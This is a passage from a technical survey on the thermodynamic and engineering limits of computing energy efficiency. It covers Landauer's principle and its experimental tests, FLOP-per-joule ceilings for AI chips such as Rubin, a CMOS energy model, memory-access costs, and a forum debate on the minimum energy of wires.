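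*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) reviews objections to Landauer's principle. One, from the philosophers John Earman and John Norton, concerns Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast gas molecules from slow ones and so creates a temperature difference without doing any work. Defenders of the second law of thermodynamics usually reply that the demon must eventually erase its memory, which takes at least as much energy as the sorting gained. Earman and Norton objected that Landauer's principle itself depends on the second law, so it cannot defend that law. Their objection is fair for the demon, but it hardly affects the limits of computers, because nobody doubts that the second law applies to them.

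Condon and colleagues accept another objection, that erasure need not waste energy permanently. If the piston rises again slowly, it returns all the work, but the particle may then be in either half, so the bit is random again. A computer needs definite results, so it can seldom recover energy this way.

### Laboratory tests

Landauer's principle went untested for half a century because nobody could measure such a small amount of heat. Physicists then learned to use the path of a small particle and the forces on it to calculate the heat.

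A group in Lyon published the first test in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives the full account. The group used a silica bead 2 micrometres across, held in water, as the memory. A laser beam jumped between two spots 10,000 times a second, which gave the bead two resting places, one for 0 and one for 1, with an energy barrier between them. To erase the bit, the group dimmed the laser until the barrier was only about 2 kT high, moved the water to drag the bead towards the 0 side, and then raised the barrier again. They repeated each version of the procedure a few hundred times.

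The average heat released by an erasure fell as the push grew longer, up to 40 seconds, and approached a constant that a fitted curve put at 0.72 kT. The prediction is 0.69 kT, and each measured average had an error of about 0.15 kT. One weakness was that the bead ended up on the wrong side in roughly 5% of runs, which the group left out of the average. Unreliable erasure has a lower minimum, equal to kT × [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] if it succeeds with probability p, or 0.49 kT at 95% success.

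*High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014) avoided this problem with a barrier of 13 kT, which the particle almost never crossed by chance. A camera located the fluorescent particle, 200 nanometres across, every 10 milliseconds. A computer then calculated the force that a trap with two resting places would exert at that point, and electrodes applied it. Extrapolating the measurements to very slow cycles gave 0.71 ± 0.03 kT as the work needed to erase a bit.

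The group also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the barrier without pushing the particle to one side, so it could end up on either side and no information was lost. This took 0.05 ± 0.03 kT, which is strong evidence that the energy use comes from the erasure, not from moving the particle. Some single erasures used less than the limit, which applies only to the average.

Other groups have tested different kinds of memory. Hong (2014), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits*, used magnets of a kind that might be used in real storage. *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature* (2016) describes that result as compatible with the limit, and reports good agreement for a micro-mechanical device. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) lists a test on a single atom, and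 another in which moving charge through a resistor without erasing known information lost much less energy than kT ln 2.

### From erasures to operations

The limit in FLOP/J depends on how many bits each operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, assumes about 10 for an operation on 8-bit numbers. Two such numbers go in and one comes out, so 8 bits are erased, and Forethought adds a little for intermediate steps. Dividing 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule by 10 gives 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J. Forethought puts current chips at about 10¹³ FLOP/J, roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude below the limit.

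Forethought's figure for current chips was high for March 2025. In dense FP8, the H100 does 2.8 × 10¹² FLOP/J and the B200 does 4.5 × 10¹², which put them 7.1 and 6.9 orders of magnitude below a ceiling of 3.5 × 10¹⁹. Rubin, at 7.6 to 9.7 × 10¹² FLOP/J, has since come close to Forethought's figure and is 6.6 to 6.7 orders of magnitude below the ceiling. The assumption of 10 bit erasures per FLOP is a much bigger source of uncertainty.

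**An ordinary circuit.** A conventional multiplier erases far more than 10 bits, because it computes many intermediate results and overwrites them. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) puts the loss in ordinary processors at up to one bit per gate per clock cycle, so the number of gates gives a rough count of erasures. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) describe a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers with 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders. A full adder adds three bits using five simple gates, and a half adder adds two bits using two gates, so the circuit has 64 gates in total.

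This multiplier is the right size for the more precise of the two common FP8 formats, which stores a sign bit, four exponent bits and three digits. The format also implies a leading 1 without storing it, so the circuit must multiply 4-digit numbers. Adding the exponents takes about 20 more gates, and adding the product to a 32-bit running total (an assumed width) takes at least 160. Including the multiplier, that makes 244 gates for a multiply-add, or about 120 per FLOP. The true number is higher, since this leaves out the circuits that line up the digits before the addition.

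Other counts are lower. *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018) assumes about 1,000 gates for a 32-bit multiply-add and one-sixteenth as many for an 8-bit one, or about 30 per 8-bit FLOP, since a multiply-add is two FLOPs. Gate counts can also overestimate the heat, because a gate with predictable inputs loses little information. Condon and colleagues analysed a standard circuit for sorting n single bits, which has about n × (log n)² gates. If the gates are ideally matched to their inputs, the circuit's heat grows only in proportion to n.

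To get down to 10 erasures, a circuit would have to run the steps that produced its intermediate results in reverse, which clears those results without erasing them. This is a limited use of reversible computing, so Forethought's ceiling already assumes a technology that today's chips do not have.

With enough of it, the number of erasures per operation could go well below 10. An operation in a matrix multiplication does not have to discard its inputs, because other operations need the same numbers. Two FP8 matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 hold 16 million bits, and multiplying them takes 2 billion FLOPs. Even if the machine discards both matrices at the end, it erases only 0.008 bits per FLOP, provided it rounds nothing along the way. No law of physics requires ten erasures per operation, but ten is a reasonable middle value.

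Getting near 0.008 would be hard because chips copy numbers to many places. Condon and colleagues show that if part of a machine erases its copy of a bit without access to the other copy, it still has to release the heat, even though the information survives elsewhere in the machine.

**Other formats.** Shorter numbers reduce the two counts differently. The information lost when two numbers become one is proportional to their length. In the gate count, the multiplier shrinks roughly with the square of the number of digits, while the adder for the running total stays the same size. With the same layout, the multiplier needs 638 gates in FP16, 64 in FP8 and 8 in FP4. The table compares both counts with Rubin's dense peak efficiency at 2,300 W.

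| Format | Erasures per FLOP, Forethought's method | Room above Rubin | Gates per FLOP, simple circuit | Room above Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 20 | 10 million-fold | 410 | 490,000-fold |
| FP8 | 10 | 4.6 million-fold | 120 | 380,000-fold |
| FP4 | 5 | 4.6 million-fold | 90 | 250,000-fold |

Ordinary circuits therefore have about 5.5 orders of magnitude of room before they reach the Landauer limit, roughly one fewer than Forethought's estimate.

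Estimates differ much more when people count something other than the arithmetic. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, allows about a million erasures per FLOP, which would put the ceiling near 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J. A million erasures is too many even for a whole GPU. According to Ho and colleagues, the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each FP16 operation it completes per cycle, and only a fraction of them switch each cycle. Even if all of them erased a bit, the minimum heat would be only about 1/1,700 of the energy the chip uses.

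At the other extreme, a study reported by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, counts only a language model's output. At 12 bits per token, the minimum energy is 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ J per token, and the study finds that chips use about 5 × 10¹⁹ times as much. This ratio is a poor guide to how far hardware can improve, because the calculation treats all the arithmetic behind a token as avoidable.

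### The cost of reliable bits

A bit needs an energy barrier to keep random thermal motion from flipping it. The chance that a random jolt carries the bit over a barrier of height E is about e^(−E/kT). If the barrier is only kT ln 2, that chance is one in two, so the memory would be useless.

If heat has one chance per clock cycle to cause an error in each of Rubin's 336 billion transistors, it has about 8 × 10²⁰ chances per second in total. Keeping the expected number of errors below one a year requires an energy barrier of about 65 kT, or 94 times the Landauer limit. This result depends little on the details, because the barrier grows only with the logarithm of the required reliability. Some AI work could perhaps accept a million times as many errors, but that would lower the barrier by only 14 kT.

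Ho and colleagues likewise allow a factor of 10 to 100 above the limit for reliability. The published estimates they collected range from about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ J per switch, or 10 to 200 times the limit. If each of the 120 gates in the simple FP8 circuit turned 65 kT into heat, the maximum efficiency would be about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/J, roughly 4,000 times Rubin's. The maximum for ordinary CMOS is lower because charging the wires also takes energy.

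This loss comes from how chips switch, and the laws of thermodynamics do not require it. Jun and colleagues erased a bit using 0.71 kT, even with a barrier of 13 kT, because they lowered the barrier slowly before moving the particle and raised it slowly afterwards. A CMOS gate instead turns the energy that protected the bit into heat every time it switches.

No method can erase a bit with perfect reliability. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe work showing that doing so would be equivalent to cooling a system to absolute zero, which takes unlimited energy, time or control complexity.

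### The cost of speed

The limit of kT ln 2 strictly applies only to an infinitely slow erasure. A faster one drives the system out of balance with its surroundings and releases extra heat, just as a piston that moves quickly has to push against a hotter gas. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) gives a minimum for devices that jump between a few distinct states:

Q ≥ kT ln 2 + kT ÷ (μ × t)

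Here t is the time allowed and μ describes how readily the device changes state. Halving the time doubles the extra heat, but a device that responds twice as fast cancels the increase.

Both of the particle experiments fit this pattern. In Lyon, the excess was about 8 kT divided by the duration in seconds, so a 10-second push used an extra 0.8 kT. In the experiment by Jun and colleagues, the particle took about 15 seconds to drift from one side to the other, and a cycle of that length used an extra 1.4 kT. Extrapolating either figure to a chip's clock cycle would give far too high an energy, because beads in water move much more slowly than electrons. The excess depends on how the time allowed compares with the device's own response time. A hypothetical switch that responded in 1 picosecond and had 40 picoseconds to erase a bit would use only about 0.04 kT extra, if it followed the same proportion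 as the particle in Jun's experiment.

In *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling*, Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022) studied a bit stored as the presence or absence of a single particle, such as an electron. Their results suggest that erasing such a bit takes at least about ħ/kT, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. At 300 K that is 25 femtoseconds (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), about 16,000 times shorter than Rubin's clock cycle. The minimum extra energy needed to erase a bit at today's clock speeds, rather than slowly, could therefore be small, but only for switches far better than transistors.

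Engineers would also need very fine control over those switches. *Finite-time Landauer principle* (2020) reports that full control over the forces on the bit can cut the energy used in fast erasure to about a tenth of that in earlier experiments and simulations. At extreme speeds, the simple formula underestimates the energy needed. *Speed limit for a highly irreversible process and tight finite-time Landauer's bound* (2022) finds that the extra energy then rises much more steeply. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that erasing many interacting bits together can save energy, because the extra work then grows more slowly than the number of bits.

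A faster circuit can also use more energy than a slower one that does the same job, even when every gate is ideal. Condon and colleagues compare two ways of checking whether n random bits are all 1. A tree of AND gates checks the bits in pairs, then checks the results in pairs, and so on. For 1,024 bits, the tree needs 10 rounds, while a chain that takes in one bit at a time needs 1,023 steps. Both give off heat from erasing the inputs. The tree's additional heat grows in proportion to n, while the chain's stays below a fixed amount however long it is.

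The chain needs less energy because its running result is almost certainly 0 after a few steps, and clearing such a bit takes almost no energy. Half of the tree's gates are in the first round, where the results are still uncertain. Fast chips need circuits with few steps in sequence, so they resemble the tree. The analysis assumes infinitely slow gates that waste no energy of their own, and real gates would add to both totals.

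### What cooling the chip gains

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a colder chip can erase bits with less heat. At 4 K, the temperature of liquid helium, the limit is 75 times lower than at 300 K. But the heat still has to get out of the cold chip and into a warm room, and that takes a refrigerator. By the laws of thermodynamics, moving an amount of heat Q from a cold temperature T₁ to a warm one T₂ takes work of at least Q × (T₂ − T₁) ÷ T₁. The total energy per erased bit is then

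kT₁ ln 2 + kT₁ ln 2 × (T₂ − T₁) ÷ T₁ = kT₂ ln 2

This is the limit at room temperature, so cooling the chip saves no energy even with a perfect refrigerator. With a real refrigerator, cooling increases the total. If the refrigerator needed five times the ideal work (an assumed figure), erasing a bit at 4 K would take about five times as much energy in total as the limit at 300 K. Frank therefore defines T as the temperature of the place where the heat finally ends up.

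Today's chips use far more energy than the Landauer limit, so cooling affects them mainly in ways other than lowering that limit. The energy a CMOS circuit uses to switch, CV², does not depend directly on temperature, but cold transistors leak less and so can work at a lower voltage. At 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, an ideal refrigerator uses 2.9 J of work to remove each joule of heat from the chip, for a total of 3.9 J. To break even, the chip would have to run at about half its usual voltage, for example 0.35 volts instead of 0.7. If the refrigerator needed five times the ideal work, the chip would have to run at about 0.18 volts. In 2014, Markov regarded both refrigerated low-power CMOS and superconducting circuits as impractical.

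Cold surroundings can reduce the energy a computation needs, because heat flows into them without a refrigerator. A data centre that releases its heat at 273 K instead of 300 K has a 9% lower Landauer limit. Deep space, at about 3 K, would in principle allow a much lower limit, but a radiator gives off heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. At 30 K the limit would be a tenth of its value at 300 K, but each watt of heat would need 10,000 times as much radiator area.

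## How much more efficient ordinary silicon chips can become

By the Landauer limit, a simple multiplier circuit could do a few hundred thousand times more operations per joule than Rubin does. Conventional chips will stop well short of that, because their gates and wires turn stored energy into heat each time the circuit switches. In 2023, Ho and colleagues' central estimate was that such chips could reach 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J in FP4 if engineers optimised them for efficiency above all else. They equate this to about 200 times the H100's efficiency.

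### Where the energy goes today

Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* that switching one transistor of a current design takes 30 to 50 attojoules (aJ, 10⁻¹⁸ J). The logic for one multiply-add takes 0.1 to 5 picojoules (pJ, 10⁻¹² J), thousands of times as much, because it involves thousands of switches and the wires between them.

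The wires use about as much energy as the transistors, and possibly more. Mamaluy and colleagues attribute up to half of the total to each. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which wires used about half of the switching power. They think the share has grown since, because transistors have shrunk while the capacitance of a millimetre of wire has hardly changed. In smartphone processors, the wires use more energy than the gates, according to *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026).

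The energy needed to move a bit rises steeply with distance. According to *Attojoule Optoelectronics for Low-Energy Information Processing and Communications* (Miller, 2016), storing a bit in a memory cell takes about 10 femtojoules (fJ, 10⁻¹⁵ J), but reading it from another chip takes about 5,000 fJ, almost all of it for the connection between the chips.

AI chips keep most of their numbers in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a new AI processor, cites an energy use of 3.44 pJ per bit for HBM3E. In its breakdown, opening a row of memory cells takes 0.18 pJ and the interface to the processor takes 0.25 pJ, so most of the energy goes into the wires across the memory dies and the links between them. In *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026), Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues estimate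 6.2 to 6.7 pJ per bit for the newer HBM4, using a model they checked against real chips. Part of the difference may come from the data, since a wire uses energy only when its value changes. In their tests on older HBM2 chips, flipping every signal on one set of internal wires raised power by 29% compared with holding the signals constant.

| Step | Energy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one transistor | 30–50 aJ | Mamaluy and colleagues |
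| Storing a bit in a memory cell | 10 fJ | Miller |
| One FP4 FLOP on Rubin, at peak throughput | 51–66 fJ | chip power ÷ throughput |
| Carrying a bit across a chip | 600 fJ | Miller |
| Sending a bit to another chip | 1–10 pJ | Ho and colleagues |
| Reading a bit from HBM | 3.4–6.7 pJ | *RPU*; Olgun and colleagues |

### A model with two terms

Ho and colleagues add up the energy that the transistors and the wires use for each operation:

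**Energy per FLOP = Q_S × N_T + C_L × L × N × V²**

**Q_S** is the heat from one transistor switch. Its range, 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J, is slightly wider than that of the published estimates for reliable switches. The paper incorrectly gives the Landauer limit at 300 K as 4 × 10⁻²¹ J, which is kT. The correct value is kT ln 2, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J. The error doesn't affect the result, because the range is based on the published estimates.

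**N_T** is the number of transistors that switch per FLOP, from 30 to 3,000. The 4-bit multiplier with 64 gates needs 368 transistors, which Ho and colleagues reduce to 300 because designing the circuit as a whole saves some. The minimum of 30 assumes that only about 10% of these switch each cycle, as in a typical chip. The maximum assumes that every transistor switches and that control circuits and other overhead increase their number tenfold. This factor of ten is based on the H100. If a third of the H100's transistors serve FP16 arithmetic, it has about 49,000 of these for each operation it completes per cycle, while a 16-bit multiplier alone needs about 4,800.

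**C_L** is the capacitance of a metre of wire, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads today. It has barely changed across 15 years of industry reports, and the industry's 2022 roadmap keeps it the same for the next 15. Replacing the insulator around the wires with empty space would reduce it by a factor of about four at most. Spacing the wires further apart would also reduce it, but would make the chip larger and its wires longer. The range runs from no improvement to a tenfold one.

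**L** is the average length of wire that each switch has to charge. To estimate it, Ho and colleagues assume that all of the H100's 700 W goes into charging wires at 1 volt, with 10% of transistors switching per cycle. This gives 240 nm of wire per transistor, five times the 48 nm spacing between transistor gates in a 3 nm process. They keep the factor of five and let the spacing fall to between 38 nm, the roadmap's projection for 2037, and 2.5 nm, based on the smallest transistors that researchers consider possible. L therefore ranges from 12.5 to 190 nm. The paper gives the H100's transistor count as 8 × 10¹¹, ten times too many, but its 240 nm follows from the correct figure of 8 × 10¹⁰.

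**N** is the number of wires charged per FLOP. In the model, each transistor that switches charges one wire, so N also ranges from 30 to 3,000.

**V** is the supply voltage. It is about 0.7 volts today, and the range is 0.1 to 0.6 volts. The formula uses CV², the energy of switching from 0 to 1 and back.

| Quantity | Range in the model | Geometric midpoint | Today, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q_S | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ J |
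| N_T and N | 30 to 3,000 | 300 | 1,000 (Rubin, FP4) |
| C_L | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ F/m | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m |
| L | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm | 240 nm |
| V | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.245 V | 0.7 V |

The model leaves out leakage, which once looked like a serious problem. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors of an older, flat design would leak 520 W, equal to most of the H100's power. Modern chips use FinFETs, transistors whose gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon and shuts off the current far better. One study measured a leakage of 2 × 10⁻¹³ amperes per FinFET, so 80 billion of them would leak only 0.01 W. A chip that did 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the model's central efficiency would use about 0.2 W for switching, 20 times as much. Leakage takes a larger but still small share of the energy in real processors, partly because faster transistors leak more. One 2014 study put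 it below 2% of a processor's energy, and *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* implies about 10% for phones.

### Working through the midpoints

With every quantity at its geometric midpoint, the transistors use 300 × 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J, or 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ J per FLOP. Each wire has a capacitance of 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ F/m × 49 nm, or 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ farads. Charging 300 such wires to 0.245 volts and discharging them takes 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J. The transistors and wires use almost equal amounts of energy, for a total of 1.07 × 10⁻¹⁶ J per FLOP, or about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J.

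Such a chip would differ greatly from today's. At 0.245 volts, a switching energy of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J corresponds to moving four or five electrons on and off the gate. The transistor that Mamaluy and colleagues simulated has a gate capacitance of 64 × 10⁻¹⁸ farads, so it takes about 280 electrons at 0.7 volts. Each wire would need a fifth of today's length, a third of the capacitance per metre and a third of the voltage, which would cut its energy about 130-fold. The industry roadmap's figures for 2037 cut it only 1.7-fold. Each operation would also have to use fewer switches. A switch and its wire use about 64 aJ today, so Rubin's 66 fJ per FP4 operation would be enough for roughly 1,000 of them if all of the chip's energy went into switching.

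Ho and colleagues ran a simulation that repeatedly drew each quantity at random from its range, with every factor of two in the range equally likely, and calculated the efficiency each time. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, about half the value calculated from the midpoints.

The mean is lower because errors in the two terms do not cancel. If either the wires or the transistors use ten times more energy than at the midpoint and the other uses ten times less, the total is about five times the midpoint's. The total is at least as large as the larger term, so a very efficient chip needs both terms to be small. If the terms vary independently, this effect lowers the mean by a factor of about 1.8, which is nearly the whole gap. Ho and colleagues also allowed for unknown correlations between the quantities, which widened the spread a little more.

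The results have a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of five), so roughly two-thirds of them should lie between 9 × 10¹⁴ and 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/J.

### How far away the newest chip is

The H100 does not support FP4, so Ho and colleagues converted their estimate to FP16. They assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits and divided by 16, which gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J, or 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J. They estimate that CMOS efficiency can still improve 50 to 1,000-fold, with an even chance that it stops improving before it gains another factor of about 200.

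Rubin does support FP4, so the comparison needs no conversion. The estimated limit is 240 to 310 times Rubin's peak efficiency of 15 to 19 × 10¹² FLOP/J, or about 50 to 1,500 times if the estimate is off by one standard deviation in either direction. In FP16, with the same conversion as for the H100, the limit is only 130 to 170 times Rubin's peak efficiency. Three years of progress have therefore closed little of the gap to the limit that Ho and colleagues estimate.

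Some researchers think chips are much closer to the limit of their efficiency. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the floor for CMOS at around 100 fJ per operation, although its sources include Ho and colleagues, whose central estimate is about 0.2 fJ. Rubin already uses less than 100 fJ per operation in FP4, so a floor at that level could only apply to longer number formats.

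### Memory traffic

The most serious omission is memory. Ho and colleagues list about 5 pJ for reading a bit from off-chip memory, but their wire term covers only the wires inside the arithmetic units. They left memory out deliberately because they wanted an upper bound. At 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, however, reading a single bit would take as much energy as about 23,500 operations.

According to NVIDIA, Rubin can read 19.2 terabytes per second from its memory, so at full speed it can do about 230 FP4 operations for each bit it reads. At 5 pJ per bit, memory then adds 22 fJ to every operation. Even if the arithmetic used no energy, a chip with this ratio could not exceed 4.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/J, only about three times Rubin's peak efficiency. Based on the HBM4 figures from Olgun and colleagues, Rubin's memory would draw about 1,000 W at full speed, roughly half the chip's power. They measured up to 248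 W for the memory of NVIDIA's H200, an earlier GPU with a total power of 700 W.

A chip can read less data by using each number it reads in more operations. Suppose it multiplies large matrices by computing one square block of the result at a time, s numbers wide, and keeps the block's running totals on the chip. For each step it reads 2s numbers, or 8s bits in FP4, and does 2s² operations, which comes to s/4 operations per bit. Reaching 23,500 operations per bit takes a block 94,000 numbers wide. At 32 bits each, the running totals would fill 35 gigabytes of on-chip memory, but today's GPUs have only megabytes.

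Some workloads allow little reuse of data. When a language model writes text for a single user, the chip reads every parameter to produce each token and does only two operations with each one. Reading a 4-bit parameter takes 20 pJ, or 10 pJ per operation, which is at least 150 times what Rubin uses at its peak. Providers avoid most of this energy use by serving many users at once, so that each parameter they read is used for a whole batch.

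The energy needed for memory access has fallen more slowly than the energy needed for arithmetic. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) compares 45 nm and 7 nm chips and finds that the energy for arithmetic fell about threefold, while reading 64 bits from conventional memory still took 1,300 pJ. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes 250 to 450 pJ to read the same amount, largely because it is closer to the processor and connected differently. The *RPU* proposal includes a memory stack that would hold far less data and send it over shorter paths, which would reduce the energy to 1.45 pJ per bit, 2.4 times less than HBM3E.

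For a whole chip to become 200 times more efficient, memory access would therefore have to improve nearly as much as the arithmetic, or algorithms would have to read much less data. Ho and colleagues' estimate is best read as a limit for the arithmetic units alone.

### Does energy grow with the square of precision?

Dividing an FP4 figure by 16 to estimate FP16 is right for multipliers but too large a reduction for matrix multiplication as a whole, because half the operations are additions, whose energy grows more slowly with bit width. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) lists the energy of basic operations in a 45 nm process. Multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 pJ and multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2 pJ, a ratio of 15.5, which is almost exactly the square of the fourfold difference in width. Adding them takes 0.1 pJ and 0.03 pJ, a ratio of only 3.3.

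An FP16 operation needs about 4.6 times as many gates as an FP4 one, by the gate count used for the Landauer limit. If energy use were proportional to the number of gates, the limit for FP16 would be 1.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, which is more than 700 times the H100's efficiency rather than 207 times. The B200 is four times as efficient in FP4 as in FP16, and Rubin almost nine times, but these ratios do not show whether energy use follows gate count, because they also depend on how much circuitry NVIDIA chose to give each format.

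The FP4 estimate is less sensitive to this. Ho and colleagues counted the transistors of a multiplier for 4-bit whole numbers and left out addition. A real FP4 multiplier is smaller, but the adder is larger. About 90 gates per FLOP, with four to six transistors per gate, gives 360 to 540 transistors, close to the 300 in the model.

### How low the voltage can go

Wire energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so small differences in the guess for V change the estimate a lot. Lowering the guess from 0.6 to 0.1 volts cuts the estimated wire energy 36-fold.

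A transistor does not turn off completely. In an ideal one at room temperature, the current falls tenfold for every 60 millivolts (mV) drop in gate voltage. With a supply voltage of 245 mV, the on current can be about 12,000 times the off current, but at 100 mV it can be only 46 times. Richard Swanson and James Meindl calculated in the 1970s that CMOS logic can work down to 36 mV, where the ratio is four. Ho and colleagues accept the theory but doubt that anyone could build a complex chip that runs at such a low voltage, because correcting the errors would take more energy than the low voltage saved.

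Leakage makes the best voltage higher than the lowest possible one. A transistor has to carry enough current when on to charge its wire in time, and this determines how much it leaks when off. If d switches happen in sequence during a clock cycle, a is the share of transistors that switch, and S is the voltage for a tenfold change in current, then

leakage energy ÷ switching energy ≈ (d ÷ a) × 10^(−V/S)

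With an assumed 20 switches in sequence, 10% of transistors switching and S at the ideal 60 mV, leakage adds 2% to the switching energy at 0.245 volts and 9% at 0.2 volts. At 0.1 volts, leakage is more than four times the switching energy. Total energy is lowest at about 0.16 volts, or 0.2 volts for a less ideal transistor with an S of 75 mV. A slower clock does not change this, because the transistors then have more time to leak. Ho and colleagues cite a study by Zhai and others that also found a minimum at around 0.2 volts, for a multiplier.

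The worked example at 0.245 volts is therefore still possible, but the model's most optimistic cases, which combine 0.1 volts with no leakage, are not. According to another paper that Ho and colleagues cite, practical chips may need at least 0.5 volts: 0.2 volts to keep leakage acceptable and 0.3 volts more to deliver enough current. At 0.5 volts, with everything else at its midpoint, the efficiency falls from 9 × 10¹⁵ to 3.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J.

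NVIDIA has built a small test chip that shows the benefits and drawbacks of lower voltage. Dally reports that the chip, made in a 5 nm process, ran at between 0.46 and 1.05 volts. At the lowest voltage, it did 95.6 × 10¹² operations per joule on 4-bit whole numbers. This is five to six times Rubin's peak efficiency in FP4 and about a fiftieth of Ho and colleagues' central estimate. The comparison with Rubin favors the test chip, because half of its input numbers were zeros, which saves energy, and because it lacks Rubin's memory stacks and long-distance links.

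The test chip's clock ranged from 152 to 1,760 MHz. If the chip runs slowest at its lowest voltage, an operator using that voltage would need almost twelve times as much silicon to do the same work as at top speed. Few operators would buy that much extra silicon while hardware costs so much more than electricity.

### Is there a floor for wires?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and computer hardware on the forum LessWrong, argued that ordinary chip wires already use close to the minimum energy physically possible. Steven Byrnes, who trained as a physicist, replied that no such minimum exists and that wires could in principle use almost a million times less energy.

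Cannell started from the energy needed to keep a bit reliable at high speed, about 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ J, or 39 kT at room temperature). He modelled a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron, with each tile using that much energy to copy the bit from the one before it. A millimetre holds a million tiles, so sending a bit that far takes on the order of 100 fJ, or perhaps 10 fJ at a much lower voltage with elaborate error correction. The first estimate is close to the figure for real chips, where charging and draining a millimetre of ordinary wire at 0.7 volts takes 98 fJ. Cannell added that nerve fibres use a similar amount of energy per millimetre, and thought it was no coincidence that evolution and engineers had reached similar values with such different materials.

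Byrnes rejected the division of wires into tiles because when the voltage rises at one end of a short wire, it rises almost simultaneously along the rest. Neighbouring sections therefore never hold different bits, and there is nothing to copy or erase. A signal only has to stand out from the electrical noise, and Byrnes estimates that 0.7 mV is enough on a typical wire. Transistors need about 500 mV, because the gate voltage has to raise or lower an energy barrier many times higher than kT for each electron. Chips use this same voltage on the wires, which is about 700 times what the wires need. Because energy grows with the square of the voltage, the wires use about 500,000 times more energy than they would at 0.7 mV.

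The argument comes from Eli Yablonovitch's *Will a New Milli-Volt Switch Replace the Transistor for Digital Applications?* He proposes replacing the transistor with a switch that works at the wires' voltage.

Byrnes attributed the good fit of Cannell's prediction to coincidence. A nanometre of wire has a capacitance of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ farads, so charging it to 1 volt takes about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ J, which is close to an electronvolt. Both accounts therefore predict about the same energy for today's chips, and distinguishing them requires a different kind of wire.

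*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, a summary of the debate, includes one such test, a calculation by a commenter called spxtr. A 100-metre commercial coaxial cable carrying 1 W of signal at 5 GHz loses about 0.9 W as heat, but the signal that arrives is still strong enough to carry 160 gigabits per second. The loss is about 0.06 fJ per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure.

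Cannell replied that the limit was meant for tightly packed wires at the nanometre scale. A thick cable spreads each bit over a much larger structure, so it saves energy by using space that a chip does not have. The claim was now about a trade-off between size and energy, which is far more plausible than a universal minimum. But the tile picture does not establish the trade-off either. Another participant traced the picture to papers about the densest possible chips, in which the energy per tile comes from delivering a signal reliably to several transistors at once, not from moving the signal along.

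The debate was part of a contest for the best technical arguments, and Cannell helped pay for the prizes. The winners were Byrnes, DaemonicSigil (a commenter) and Ege Erdil (who wrote the CMOS model with two others). The organiser, a self-described layman who had earlier given a talk supporting Cannell's view, came to think the tile model was probably invalid.

Byrnes has the stronger argument on the physics, but did not expect chips to change soon. Byrnes's suggestions include a tiny converter in front of every transistor to step up the voltage, and mechanical switches that respond to much smaller voltages. Nobody has made either work in a commercial chip. *Spintronic Switches for Ultra Low Energy On-Chip and Inter-Chip Current-Mode Interconnects* (2013) calculates that a link with magnetic switches and a signal of about 10 mV could send one bit across 10 mm using 0.65 fJ. That is roughly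 1,500 times less energy than an ordinary wire uses at 0.7 volts, but the switches existed only in simulation. Using a smaller voltage on long wires with ordinary transistors at both ends is more realistic, but NVIDIA's *High-speed Low-power On-chip Global Signaling Design Overview* warns that tight limits on power and area, along with the messy conditions inside large chips, make this hard.

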